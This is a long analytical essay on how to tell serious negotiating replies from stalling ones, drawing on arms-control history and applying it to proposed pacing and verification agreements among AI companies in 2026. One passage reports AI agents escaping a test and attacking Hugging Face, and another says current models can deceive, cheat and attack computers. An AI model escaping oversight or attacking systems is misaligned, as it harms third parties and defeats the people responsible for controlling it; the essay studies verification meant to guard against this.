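In a poll for Time after the summit, 45 per cent of Americans mainly blamed Gorbachev for the failure and 14 per cent mainly blamed Reagan. Sixty-nine per cent thought Reagan had been right to refuse limits on SDI. In the White House's own surveys, his approval rose from 64 to 73 per cent, although Time warned that such gains usually vanish within about two weeks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did summit boost Reagan politically?* reported that 68 per cent felt he had not missed a chance for a meaningful agreement. Americans had heard much more from Reagan than from Gorbachev and already distrusted the Soviet Union, so the polls are weak evidence of how well the publicity worked and no evidence of who was responsible.

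Williamson and Sievert's *Who Gets Blamed When Congress and the President Collide?* reports experimental evidence that people who learned Congress had knowingly provoked a veto were more likely to blame Congress for the bill's failure, even after the researchers accounted for party loyalty and approval of the president. A proposer therefore risks blame if it makes an offer designed to be refused, and a responder can defend itself by showing that the proposer expected a refusal.

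Blaming others can also make a leader look weak. Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that people viewed political executives more favourably when they accepted responsibility for a crisis than when they deflected it. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, gave Americans randomly assigned endings to an international crisis scenario and found that they viewed the president most favourably when the foreign state made a concession. A president therefore has some reason to want a deal, and not only an excuse for failing to get one, at least if the other side makes the concession. All three studies were about American politicians, and AI companies' customers or investors may react differently.

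### Refusals that shelter other governments

When one party has openly refused a measure, the others can support it without having to show that they would carry it out. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. Governments began negotiating one in 1995, and by spring 2001 they had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. On 25 July, the American delegate rejected it and said redrafting could not save it. He argued that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats, who can hide a weapons programme in a small laboratory.

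The objection had merit, but American negotiators had caused some of the weakness they complained about. They had spent years narrowing the inspections, partly to protect drug companies and defence laboratories. Still, the US government refused openly and gave its reasons.

That refusal benefited other governments, including Russia and Iran, which no longer had to decide whether to sign. Russia had asked for definitions and thresholds that Western governments thought would create loopholes, and Iran was among those seeking looser export controls. Supporters of the protocol could have adopted it without the United States and invited others to join later. None did, perhaps because inspections seemed pointless without the largest biotechnology industry, or because some supporters were relieved to avoid them.

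Pakistan has played a similar role in talks on fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. In May 2009, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed to negotiate a ban on producing more of it for weapons. Pakistan joined the consensus but has since used the conference's consensus rule to keep the talks from starting. It argues that a ban covering only future production would preserve India's advantage in existing stocks. It also objects that a 2008 exemption from nuclear trade rules lets India import fuel for its power stations and save its own uranium for bombs.

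Pakistan has stated its objection openly, and a treaty that covered existing stocks would answer much of it. It is harder to judge whether some other governments want a ban. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons. China has never formally announced a halt, India continues production, and Israel has shown little enthusiasm for a treaty. None of these three has to commit itself as long as Pakistan blocks the talks. Each could show that it wants a ban by declaring a halt of its own. India and China might reasonably reply that they will stop only when their rivals do, but they would then have to defend that position themselves.

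### A deadline and two accusations

A deadline can force a decision, but it can also make the other side look responsible for a break that the side setting it already wants. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and later said the missile, the 9M729, had a range of less than 500 kilometres, the shortest range the treaty covered. On 20 October 2018, President Trump said the United States would leave the treaty. Six weeks later, his administration gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance.

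In January 2019, Russia displayed a 9M729 launcher and missile container at an exhibition centre outside Moscow. American officials stayed away because they could not judge the missile's range from a parked launcher. Both sides suspended the INF Treaty in early February, and it ended on 2 August.

NATO's members endorsed the American accusation, and the Dutch government said that its own information confirmed it. The United States had been complaining for more than four years, so the 60-day deadline was hardly a surprise. But Trump had announced the withdrawal before he set the deadline. He had also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, an objection that would have remained even if Russia had destroyed every 9M729.

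Russia's main countercharge was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The United States said the launchers lacked the necessary equipment. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, it fired a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The test made Russia's concern seem more plausible but did not prove that the launchers in Romania had broken the treaty.

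Russia probably broke the treaty, and the United States chose to end it. Each government publicised the part that blamed the other. Mutual inspections of the missile and the launchers could have tested both accusations. President Putin proposed something similar in October 2020, more than a year after the treaty ended.

### "The other side would not stop"

A company or government can also blame a rival for refusing an agreement that nobody has offered it. "The other side would not stop" may mean that the rival would continue if the speaker stopped alone, or that it would continue even under a mutual halt that both could check. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. A rival's racing now does not prove either claim, because a company that prefers mutual restraint will still race while it expects its competitors to.

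When Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests for 19 months and the United States carried on, he could say from experience that the other side would not stop. American officials had no such evidence when they decided to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi urged Washington to invite other countries to renounce the weapon, and argued that the United States could probably detect a test if anyone cheated. Truman ordered work to continue in January 1950 without making the offer, so he never tested the claim that the Soviet Union would not stop. The claim was probably true. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

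Even a rival's acceptance can be misleading if nobody checks that it complies. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning them in 1972, then greatly expanded a secret programme to make them. An offer must include verification to test whether a rival is willing to stop.

A refusal is evidence that a rival is unwilling to stop only if a willing rival would probably have accepted. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that its rival is unwilling, and that an unwilling rival would refuse any offer 95 per cent of the time. If a willing rival would refuse a fair offer 40 per cent of the time out of distrust, a refusal raises the government's confidence to about 85 per cent. If the offer is so one-sided that a willing rival would also refuse it 95 per cent of the time, a refusal leaves the government's confidence at 70 per cent.

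The claim is especially convenient when it concerns a party outside the talks. Two American AI companies might both be able to accept a limit and still tell the public that China would never comply, as Trump's appeals to Chinese competition imply. They may be right, but their case would be much stronger if they could identify a fair, verifiable offer that Beijing had refused. They could also agree on a limit that would lapse if Chinese developers came within a stated distance of them. Some measures, such as protecting models from theft by any rival, are worthwhile whatever China does.

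## Telling a serious reply from a stalling one

A cautious party and an obstructive one often give the same answer. Suppose an AI company proposes outside testing and a competitor replies, "We agree in principle, but the details need work." The competitor could want testing, or it could hope to delay it for a year by arguing over the details. The reply is evidence of seriousness only to the extent that serious competitors give it more often than stalling ones do.

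Suppose the proposer starts with even odds that its rival is serious. The percentages for each kind of party are invented.

| Reply | Serious parties that give it | Stallers that give it | Chance that this rival is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees in principle | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Admits inspectors | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Refuses inspectors | 40% | 90% | 31% |

The last column can be checked with a hypothetical group of 100 serious rivals and 100 stallers. Ninety of the serious rivals and 80 of the stallers agree in principle, so 90 of the 170 that agree, or 53 per cent, are serious. Sixty serious rivals and 10 stallers admit inspectors, so 60 of the 70 that admit them, or 86 per cent, are serious. The other 40 serious rivals and 90 stallers refuse inspectors, so 40 of the 130 that refuse, or 31 per cent, are serious.

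Agreement in principle barely changes the odds that a reply is serious, because almost everyone offers it. Even if each such statement were independent evidence, a proposer would need 16 of them to learn as much as it would from a rival admitting inspectors once. The statements are not independent, because a staller that has agreed in principle once can easily do so again.

The starting odds matter too. A proposer that gives its rival only a 20 per cent chance of being serious should raise that to 60 per cent if the rival admits inspectors and lower it to 10 per cent if it refuses. Two observers who start with different odds can therefore see the same inspectors admitted and honestly disagree about whether the rival is serious.

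Nobody has counted how often serious parties refuse inspectors, so the 40 per cent in the table is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If 80 per cent of serious parties refused, a refusal would lower the chance that a party is serious only from 50 to 47 per cent.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a signal costly. One is to tie hands, which means creating a penalty that the leader suffers only if they later back out, such as voters' anger over a broken public promise. Leaders can also sink costs by spending resources at the start, whatever happens afterwards, as a government does when it mobilises troops.

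An AI company could sink costs by spending $100 million on equipment that lets inspectors monitor its data centres. It could tie its hands by depositing $500 million with a third party and agreeing to forfeit the money if it breaks its promise. A sincere company would keep its promise and get the deposit back, so tying its hands can be a cheap way to make the promise believable.

The deposit deters a staller only if cheating is likely to be exposed. Suppose a staller has deposited $500 million and expects to gain $300 million by deceiving its rival. With a 60 per cent chance of exposure, it expects to lose $300 million of its deposit and so break even, which means any larger deposit would deter it. With a 20 per cent chance, it expects to lose only $100 million, so it still expects to profit from the deception.

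A staller will also buy the monitoring equipment if the deception is worth more to it than the $100 million the equipment costs. Spending up front therefore distinguishes a serious company from a staller only when the serious company values the agreement more than the staller values the deception. A staller that could win the whole race by deceiving its rival might value the deception very highly.

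In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he acknowledged as a puzzle that real leaders sometimes do. He was writing about foreign policy, especially crises, where a leader who backs down may anger voters. An AI company has no voters, and its investors might be pleased if it abandoned an expensive promise, so it may need a contract or a deposit to tie its hands.

Markets can also make a mere statement costly. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* presents a theory in which businesses make expensive changes because they expect two governments to cooperate, which makes a leader's stated intention informative. Similarly, if an AI company announced a six-month pause and its customers moved to a competitor, it would start losing revenue before the pause began.

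### How large a first step should be

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how two trustworthy parties might learn that they can trust each other. In his account of reassurance, one of them takes a step large enough that an untrustworthy party would not take it, but small enough that a trustworthy one would accept the risk.

Suppose two companies are considering a 20-week pause. A trustworthy company has the assurance game preferences set out earlier. It gets 4 if both pause, 3 if it races while its rival pauses, 2 if both race and 1 if it pauses alone. An untrustworthy company has the prisoner's dilemma preferences, which are the same except that it gets 3 if both pause and 4 if it races while its rival pauses. Each company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is trustworthy. If they had to decide on all 20 weeks at once, even two trustworthy companies would race, because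 each would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other was trustworthy before it would pause.

They can do better by splitting the pause into two stages and starting the second only if both have completed the first. Let *f* be the first stage's share of the 20 weeks.

- An untrustworthy company loses 1 point by pausing in the first stage, whatever its rival does, which comes to *f* after allowing for the stage's length. In return it gets a 30 per cent chance of facing a trustworthy rival that pauses alone in the second stage. That would bring it 4 instead of 2, so the deception is worth 0.6(1 − *f*) on average. It will not imitate a trustworthy company if *f* is above 0.375, or 7.5 weeks.
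- A trustworthy company that pauses in the first stage has a 30 per cent chance of gaining 1 point and a 70 per cent chance of losing 1, for an average loss of 0.4*f*. If its rival is trustworthy too, both will pause in the second stage, and this prospect is also worth 0.6(1 − *f*). It will take the risk if *f* is below 0.6, or 12 weeks.

A first stage of ten weeks would therefore reveal which companies are trustworthy, but a two-week stage would not, because an untrustworthy company would be willing to give up two weeks to exploit its rival for the other 18. The drawback of Osgood's advice to begin with small steps is that a step can be so safe that even an untrustworthy company would take it.

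Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute over whether such signals can work. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, expect even states that mean no harm to compete. Other theorists reply that harmless states should always be able to find a signal of the right size. In the example, the range of suitable sizes shrinks as trust falls. If each company saw only a 5 per cent chance that the other was trustworthy, the first stage would have to last between 1.8 and 2 weeks, and no company can judge a rival's preferences that precisely.

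The scheme also works only if each company can confirm that the other has paused, which usually requires some form of inspection.

### Why a serious party may refuse inspectors

Inspectors looking for cheating also learn other things about the side they inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

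Suppose a company gains 3 by cheating if nobody notices and loses 2 if inspectors catch it. It will comply if the chance of detection, *d*, is at least 60 per cent. More thorough inspections raise *d*, but they also let the rival learn more about the company. Suppose the rival could get 5*d* by breaking the agreement and using what it had learned, while keeping the agreement is worth 4 to it. It will keep the agreement as long as *d* is no higher than 80 per cent, so inspections that catch cheating between 60 and 80 per cent of the time would satisfy both sides. If the inspectors see more valuable secrets, so that the rival could get 8*d*, the upper limit falls to 50 per cent. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides, even though both would gain from an agreement.

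Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but he obstructed inspections until the American invasion of 2003. He mostly blocked access to his palaces and the office that managed his personal security. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings captured after the invasion show that his officials discussed the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials nevertheless took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

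In the table's terms, they underestimated the likelihood of innocent refusals. Saddam was not sincere about disarming, since he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, but his refusals were poor evidence that he had weapons at the time. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is less certain, because a government that was already trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason to invade.

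Democracies have refused inspectors too. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces because they would have exposed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and the French might have stopped relying on that promise if they had seen how few supplies the British had. The great powers did limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count.

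A party with an honest objection can still look for a check that reveals less. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Another option is a neutral inspector that reports only whether a party has complied. But each side must believe that the inspector is impartial and free of the other side's spies, which is hard to guarantee after Iraq.

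Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they examined account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their explanation fits those cases well, but any party that is stalling can also use it as a respectable excuse. A refusal on security grounds is more believable if the party refusing can say what kind of secret is at risk and suggest another way to check.

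### Inspecting AI without seeing everything

Evaluators inside an AI company might see a model's weights, which a thief could copy and run, or training methods that took years to develop. If the company works for an army, they might also learn what the army uses the models for. AI worsens this trade-off between inspection and secrecy because the same chips can run a customer-service program or help design a weapon. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such dual uses affect arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on their work to argue that the harder it is to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, the more inspectors need to see. It concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that limits on developing superintelligence might work even with imperfect inspections.

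Researchers have been looking for ways to check AI work while revealing less of it.

| Method | How it protects secrets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate buildings | Inspectors visit AI data centres that contain no military or other computing | Companies must build them that way in advance |
| Confidential computing | Special hardware protects data while certifying which program is running | Current versions do not work across the many chips that a large training run needs |
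| Zero-knowledge proofs | Mathematics shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it | They need enormous amounts of extra computing and do not hide a model's design |
| Fingerprints of data traffic | Inspectors receive codes that do not reveal the data | Nobody has built the device yet |

The idea of separate buildings comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which warns that simple, low-tech methods will be critical if governments need verification soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the limits of confidential computing but reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has suggested adding support for several chips in its next generation. The verdict on zero-knowledge proofs comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (early 2025), which considers confidential computing more promising.

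*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit between an AI data centre and the outside world. It would turn all the data passing through it into hashes, short codes that work like fingerprints. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the company would keep the data. Inspectors could later choose some hashes at random and require the company to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the work the company had declared without showing it to the inspectors. If the company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

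The device would also alter the timing and technical labels of messages so that the company could not hide information in them. The company could monitor the line to the inspectors to confirm that only hashes were leaving. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make smuggling out the results of secret work hard for a company, but it would not help with a data centre that inspectors did not know about.

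*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for tracking AI chips and enforcing limits on their use, does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. A negotiator for a government or company could accept all of its technical conclusions and still have honest reasons to refuse the methods on those grounds.

The cost of monitoring also affects how long a pause can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would need less and less time to catch up with the leader. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years, and both countries have reason to keep the agreement until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that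 to about month 32, while doubling it would leave them unable to sustain any agreement.

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out the secrets that inspections might expose. A country with much to hide might therefore refuse an agreement even if its monitoring cost is low in the model. Such a country could show good faith by helping to fund monitoring methods that reveal less.

### Six signs of a serious reply

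The signs in this table are harder for a stalling party to give than a friendly statement, but a serious party can have an honest reason for giving none of them.

| Sign | Why a staller would avoid it | Innocent explanation for its absence |
|---|---|---|
| A named negotiator with authority to agree | It loses the excuse that someone else must decide | The board or cabinet has not settled its position |
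| A specific counter-text | The other side might accept it | Engineers do not yet know what is feasible |
| A date for the next step | Everyone can see if it misses the date | It is waiting for a regulator or a supplier |
| Money or delay accepted | It would be paying for an agreement it does not want | A small company cannot afford it |
| Access granted | Inspectors might discover what it is doing | They might also expose secrets or weaknesses |
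| Conduct away from the table that fits the offer | It needs the time for its real plans | It is preparing in case the talks fail |

A negotiator without authority can mislead both sides, but isn't necessarily stalling. Some of the false negotiators in Glozman and colleagues' experiment chose to attend without the power to sign. Nitze and Kvitsinsky also lacked authority for the compromise they reached in the woods, but both were trying to reach a deal.

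A written counterproposal is especially useful because the proposer can test it by accepting. A staller can protect itself by including a clause it expects the proposer to reject, so the proposer should ask whether the responder would sign if that clause were changed. Seriousness is easier to fake with a date, because a company can promise an inspection next March and find a reason in February to postpone it, unless a contract or a deposit makes postponing expensive.

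Whether spending money or delaying a release shows seriousness depends on what the party would have done anyway. A company that announces a month's delay may simply have a model that isn't ready, which may also explain the delays at Anthropic and OpenAI. Even a real sacrifice may serve another purpose. The Soviet troop cuts of the 1950s, for example, freed workers for an economy that was short of them.

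Conduct outside the negotiations is often the hardest sign to interpret. A company that keeps buying chips while it negotiates a pause may be stalling, or it may be trying to avoid a weak position if the talks collapse. Knowing whether it has planned what to do with the chips during a pause would help distinguish the two. Violating a promise already in force, such as a temporary halt in training, is much stronger evidence of stalling.

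Some signs of a serious reply should count more than others, and the signs often appear together. A company with a good public relations team could name a negotiator, set a date and publish a counter-text in one afternoon, so seeing all three may reveal little more than seeing one. Access and real delay are harder to fake. A proposer should also not expect every sign at once. OpenAI, for example, announced its first evaluators well after Altman pledged to admit them.

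A proposer can also learn from what happens after a refusal. In the first example, a rival's refusal to admit inspectors left a 31 per cent chance that the rival was serious. Suppose the proposer then asks what the rival is afraid of revealing and offers a check designed to protect it. If, among parties that had refused inspectors, 70 per cent of the serious ones but only 15 per cent of the stalling ones would accept the new check, acceptance raises the chance that the rival is serious to 67 per cent and another refusal lowers it to 14 per cent. These figures are also invented, but they show why a proposer should not stop at the first refusal.

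### How players behave in AI race games

Real AI negotiations are too few and too recent to show how often parties that are stalling show each sign. Some researchers have turned to games in which people play the leaders of governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. The teams usually represented the United States, China and large technology companies from both countries, and they raced to develop AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

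Players often made public promises that they broke in secret. One team, playing as Microsoft, signed a treaty against advancing AI before the necessary safety research was complete, then secretly kept advancing it. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one important team chose not to.

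In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team ever did so because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players worked in AI or were training to, and company teams had often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. Talks that began near the end usually failed under time pressure, and when teams did draft a hasty agreement, some of them often broke it.

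In almost every game, at least one team championed safety, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspected that some did so to gain influence. Outcomes tended to be best when teams built trust early and agreed on thorough verification, or when they paused development before AI reached human level. Yet teams rarely prioritized audits of AI laboratories, which could have exposed some of the secret work.

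The games are weak evidence about how often real leaders would cheat. Players lose nothing by breaking a treaty in a game, and they know the game will soon end, so they have little reason to protect their reputations. The facilitator's private question also invites teams to consider cheating when they might not have thought of it themselves. Most of the players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, so their portrayal of Chinese leaders mainly shows how such people imagine China.

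The three facilitators whose recollections the study reports had helped design the game and also wrote the paper. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they did not compare teams that received different safety offers. Their results therefore cannot supply the percentages missing from the first table, but they do give a proposer a reason to arrange inspections before relying on a public promise, and long before either side thinks it is about to win.

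## How AI companies have answered calls to slow down

AI companies have twice faced a prominent public call to slow down. A nonprofit organisation made the first in March 2023, and no leading laboratory promised to do what it asked. The head of one of those laboratories made the second in September 2026, and several of his rivals praised it within hours.

### The pause letter of 2023

About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter to the whole industry. Westfield's *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) recounts that the institute wanted a pause of at least six months. During the pause, no laboratory would train a system more powerful than GPT-4, and others would be able to check that it had stopped. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.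 The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Altman replied that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If that was true, OpenAI was already doing much of what the letter asked, but it had not promised to continue. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said he did not see how a pause could work without governments.

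In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year, with an international authority to inspect their systems. The proposal was meant for future systems, because OpenAI thought the risks of existing ones were similar to those of other internet technologies. OpenAI, the company Amodei was later trying to persuade, had therefore suggested limiting the pace of AI development at least three years before his essay.

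Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, on 9 March, before the letter appeared. He announced it in July and released its first chatbot in November. Under the proposed pause, a newcomer could still spend the six months hiring staff, buying chips and training a model up to GPT-4's level, so starting xAI was consistent with the letter. But his signature is weak evidence that he was willing to slow down, because the pause would have barely restricted xAI and would have given it time to catch up.

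### What Amodei asked for in 2026

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter had made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He compared studying alignment on the models available then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

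He gave two reasons for acting now. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. This is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form a model would build its successor without human involvement. The other reason was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped, and hundreds of them took part in the attack.

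Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for that test, and that Amodei did not explain how he got from the test to a forecast of agents that could take over the internet within a year. That is a fair criticism of the forecast but a weaker objection to admitting evaluators, who could help find out whether the forecast is right.

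Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and his summary of the three steps gave no figure for the limit on speed. The first step was the most specific. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile Townhall column, quotes his promise of "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops" for the evaluators. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

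Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that when Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause in February, its chief executive and Google DeepMind's had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. In a change for the company, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic called in June for a protocol for deciding on a collective pause, probably with rival laboratories checking one another.

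### Who answered which step

The table compares the first replies of six company heads with the three steps. Most of the quotations come from The Indian Express, and Huang's comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Zuckerberg's position on regulation comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology news site The Information.

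| | Evaluators inside each company | Standards and limits among companies | Coordination with authoritarian states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | "a great idea, and we will do the same" | "we need to pace the frontier"; wants "shared standards" but offers no limit | No promise |
| Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | The same three words | The same three words |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "the direction is correct"; no promise | Points to his plan for a standards body | No promise |
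| Nadella, Microsoft | Backs independent auditors; no promise to embed them | Wants "more than just talk"; announces a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models | No promise |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | No promise | Questions new AI regulation | No promise |
| Huang, Nvidia | No promise | Calls the warnings behind the plan "irresponsible" | No promise |

Only one of the eighteen cells in the table records a promise to do what Amodei asked. Holland & Knight nevertheless wrote that Altman and Musk had joined his call. Miller (2026) was more careful, writing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed "variations" of it.

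Hassabis had called for his standards body in July, so he did not invent it to avoid Amodei's plan. Huang rejected the premise of a slowdown, saying that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". His refusal was clear, but he has a financial interest in the matter because Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that would slow down.

Altman went further on 23 September, when he told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and called for national and international standards (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). He also said that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would stay under human control (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). These statements touch the second and third steps as well as the first. But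 a rival cannot match a promise to slow down unless it knows how fast OpenAI was going and how fast OpenAI now intends to go.

Some of the companies that promised nothing in September have since accepted a form of outside checking. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December. An auditor that sees only what the company chooses to show is a weaker check than an evaluator with a company badge and laptop.

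### Whether the companies needed a waiver

Altman and Amodei were mostly discussing different things when they seemed to disagree about competition law. Amodei wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated or enabled talks about pacing. Altman saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before doing "the work of providing this confidence", by which he meant safety work. He did not claim that companies could agree on a speed limit without an exemption.

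Holland & Knight found in an analysis that existing laws give pacing agreements only partial protection, which supports the distinction. One of these laws, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, applies to joint research and standards work that the partners have registered with the government. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of that work against the harm to competition, and it replaces triple damages with single damages. Companies that write a common test for dangerous models could probably use the act more easily than companies that agree to delay their releases.

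Even Amodei's narrow waiver was meeting resistance in Washington by the time PYMNTS published *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. A company that wanted to avoid a limit on how fast it develops AI could use the lack of a waiver as an excuse. A serious company could answer the suspicion that it was doing so by publishing the limit it would sign if the law allowed. This would be a policy statement and would not require a secret agreement with competitors, though the company's lawyers would still want to check the wording.

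### The standards body

The most detailed joint project is a safety standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing it when Amodei published his essay. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

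According to 李, the planned authority would have four main functions:

- support outside testing of models before developers deploy them;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

These functions cover much of Amodei's first step and the common safety standards in his second. None limits the speed of progress, though the third might eventually do so indirectly, since a company that had promised to pause at some threshold would have to explain what the promise meant. The working group was also still debating whether the authority should run its own tests or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that already does some.

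The companies modeled the AI authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a federal agency. Without a similar legal basis, the AI authority would depend on companies choosing to join and stay. Stan reports that its enforcement powers remain undefined.

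Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would not be part of the first round of assessments. The standards could apply to them later if their models crossed a capability threshold, which the authority would set. Membership was still undecided in September.

The three companies had originally wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan reports that a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 reports that the process stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves first. Both accounts may be true, and either way the lack of government oversight is poor evidence that the companies set out to avoid it.

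It is unclear whether the authority has formally started. On 30 November, OpenAI still complained that it made important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", so common standards were evidently not yet in use. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety body founded by the same three companies and Microsoft, warned that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public concern. The new authority could show that it has a further purpose by refusing to certify an auditor that one of its founders had already hired.

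### Two proposals on one day

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own statement later that day. Lotz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they echoed Amodei's concerns, but they proposed to limit something else.

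| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | How quickly AI can help to build its successor | How capable AI becomes compared with people |
| How | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model works on future ones | Capability thresholds that rise as safety methods and human abilities improve |
| What allows progress to continue | The end of the wait, unless an agency extends it | Evidence of sufficient safeguards, beginning with people's ability to monitor the model |
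| Who decides | Congress and a qualified agency | "Society", by means they do not describe |
| What the company is doing now | Waiting 14 days, delaying a training run and holding back general releases | Publishing its progress on one measure of capability |

Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The effect of the wait depends on how often a company finishes a model. If a new model arrived every 45 days, a 14-day wait would let researchers use the newest one for 31 days before the next replaced it. With a 60-day wait, they would always be at least one generation behind, and with a 90-day wait, at least two. The proposed law would therefore slow a fast developer far more than Anthropic's own rule does.

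The period Anthropic is observing on its own is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei would require of everyone, though he said it might grow. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the shorter period to competitive pressure. That is probably right, and it fits the preferences of a company in an assurance game.

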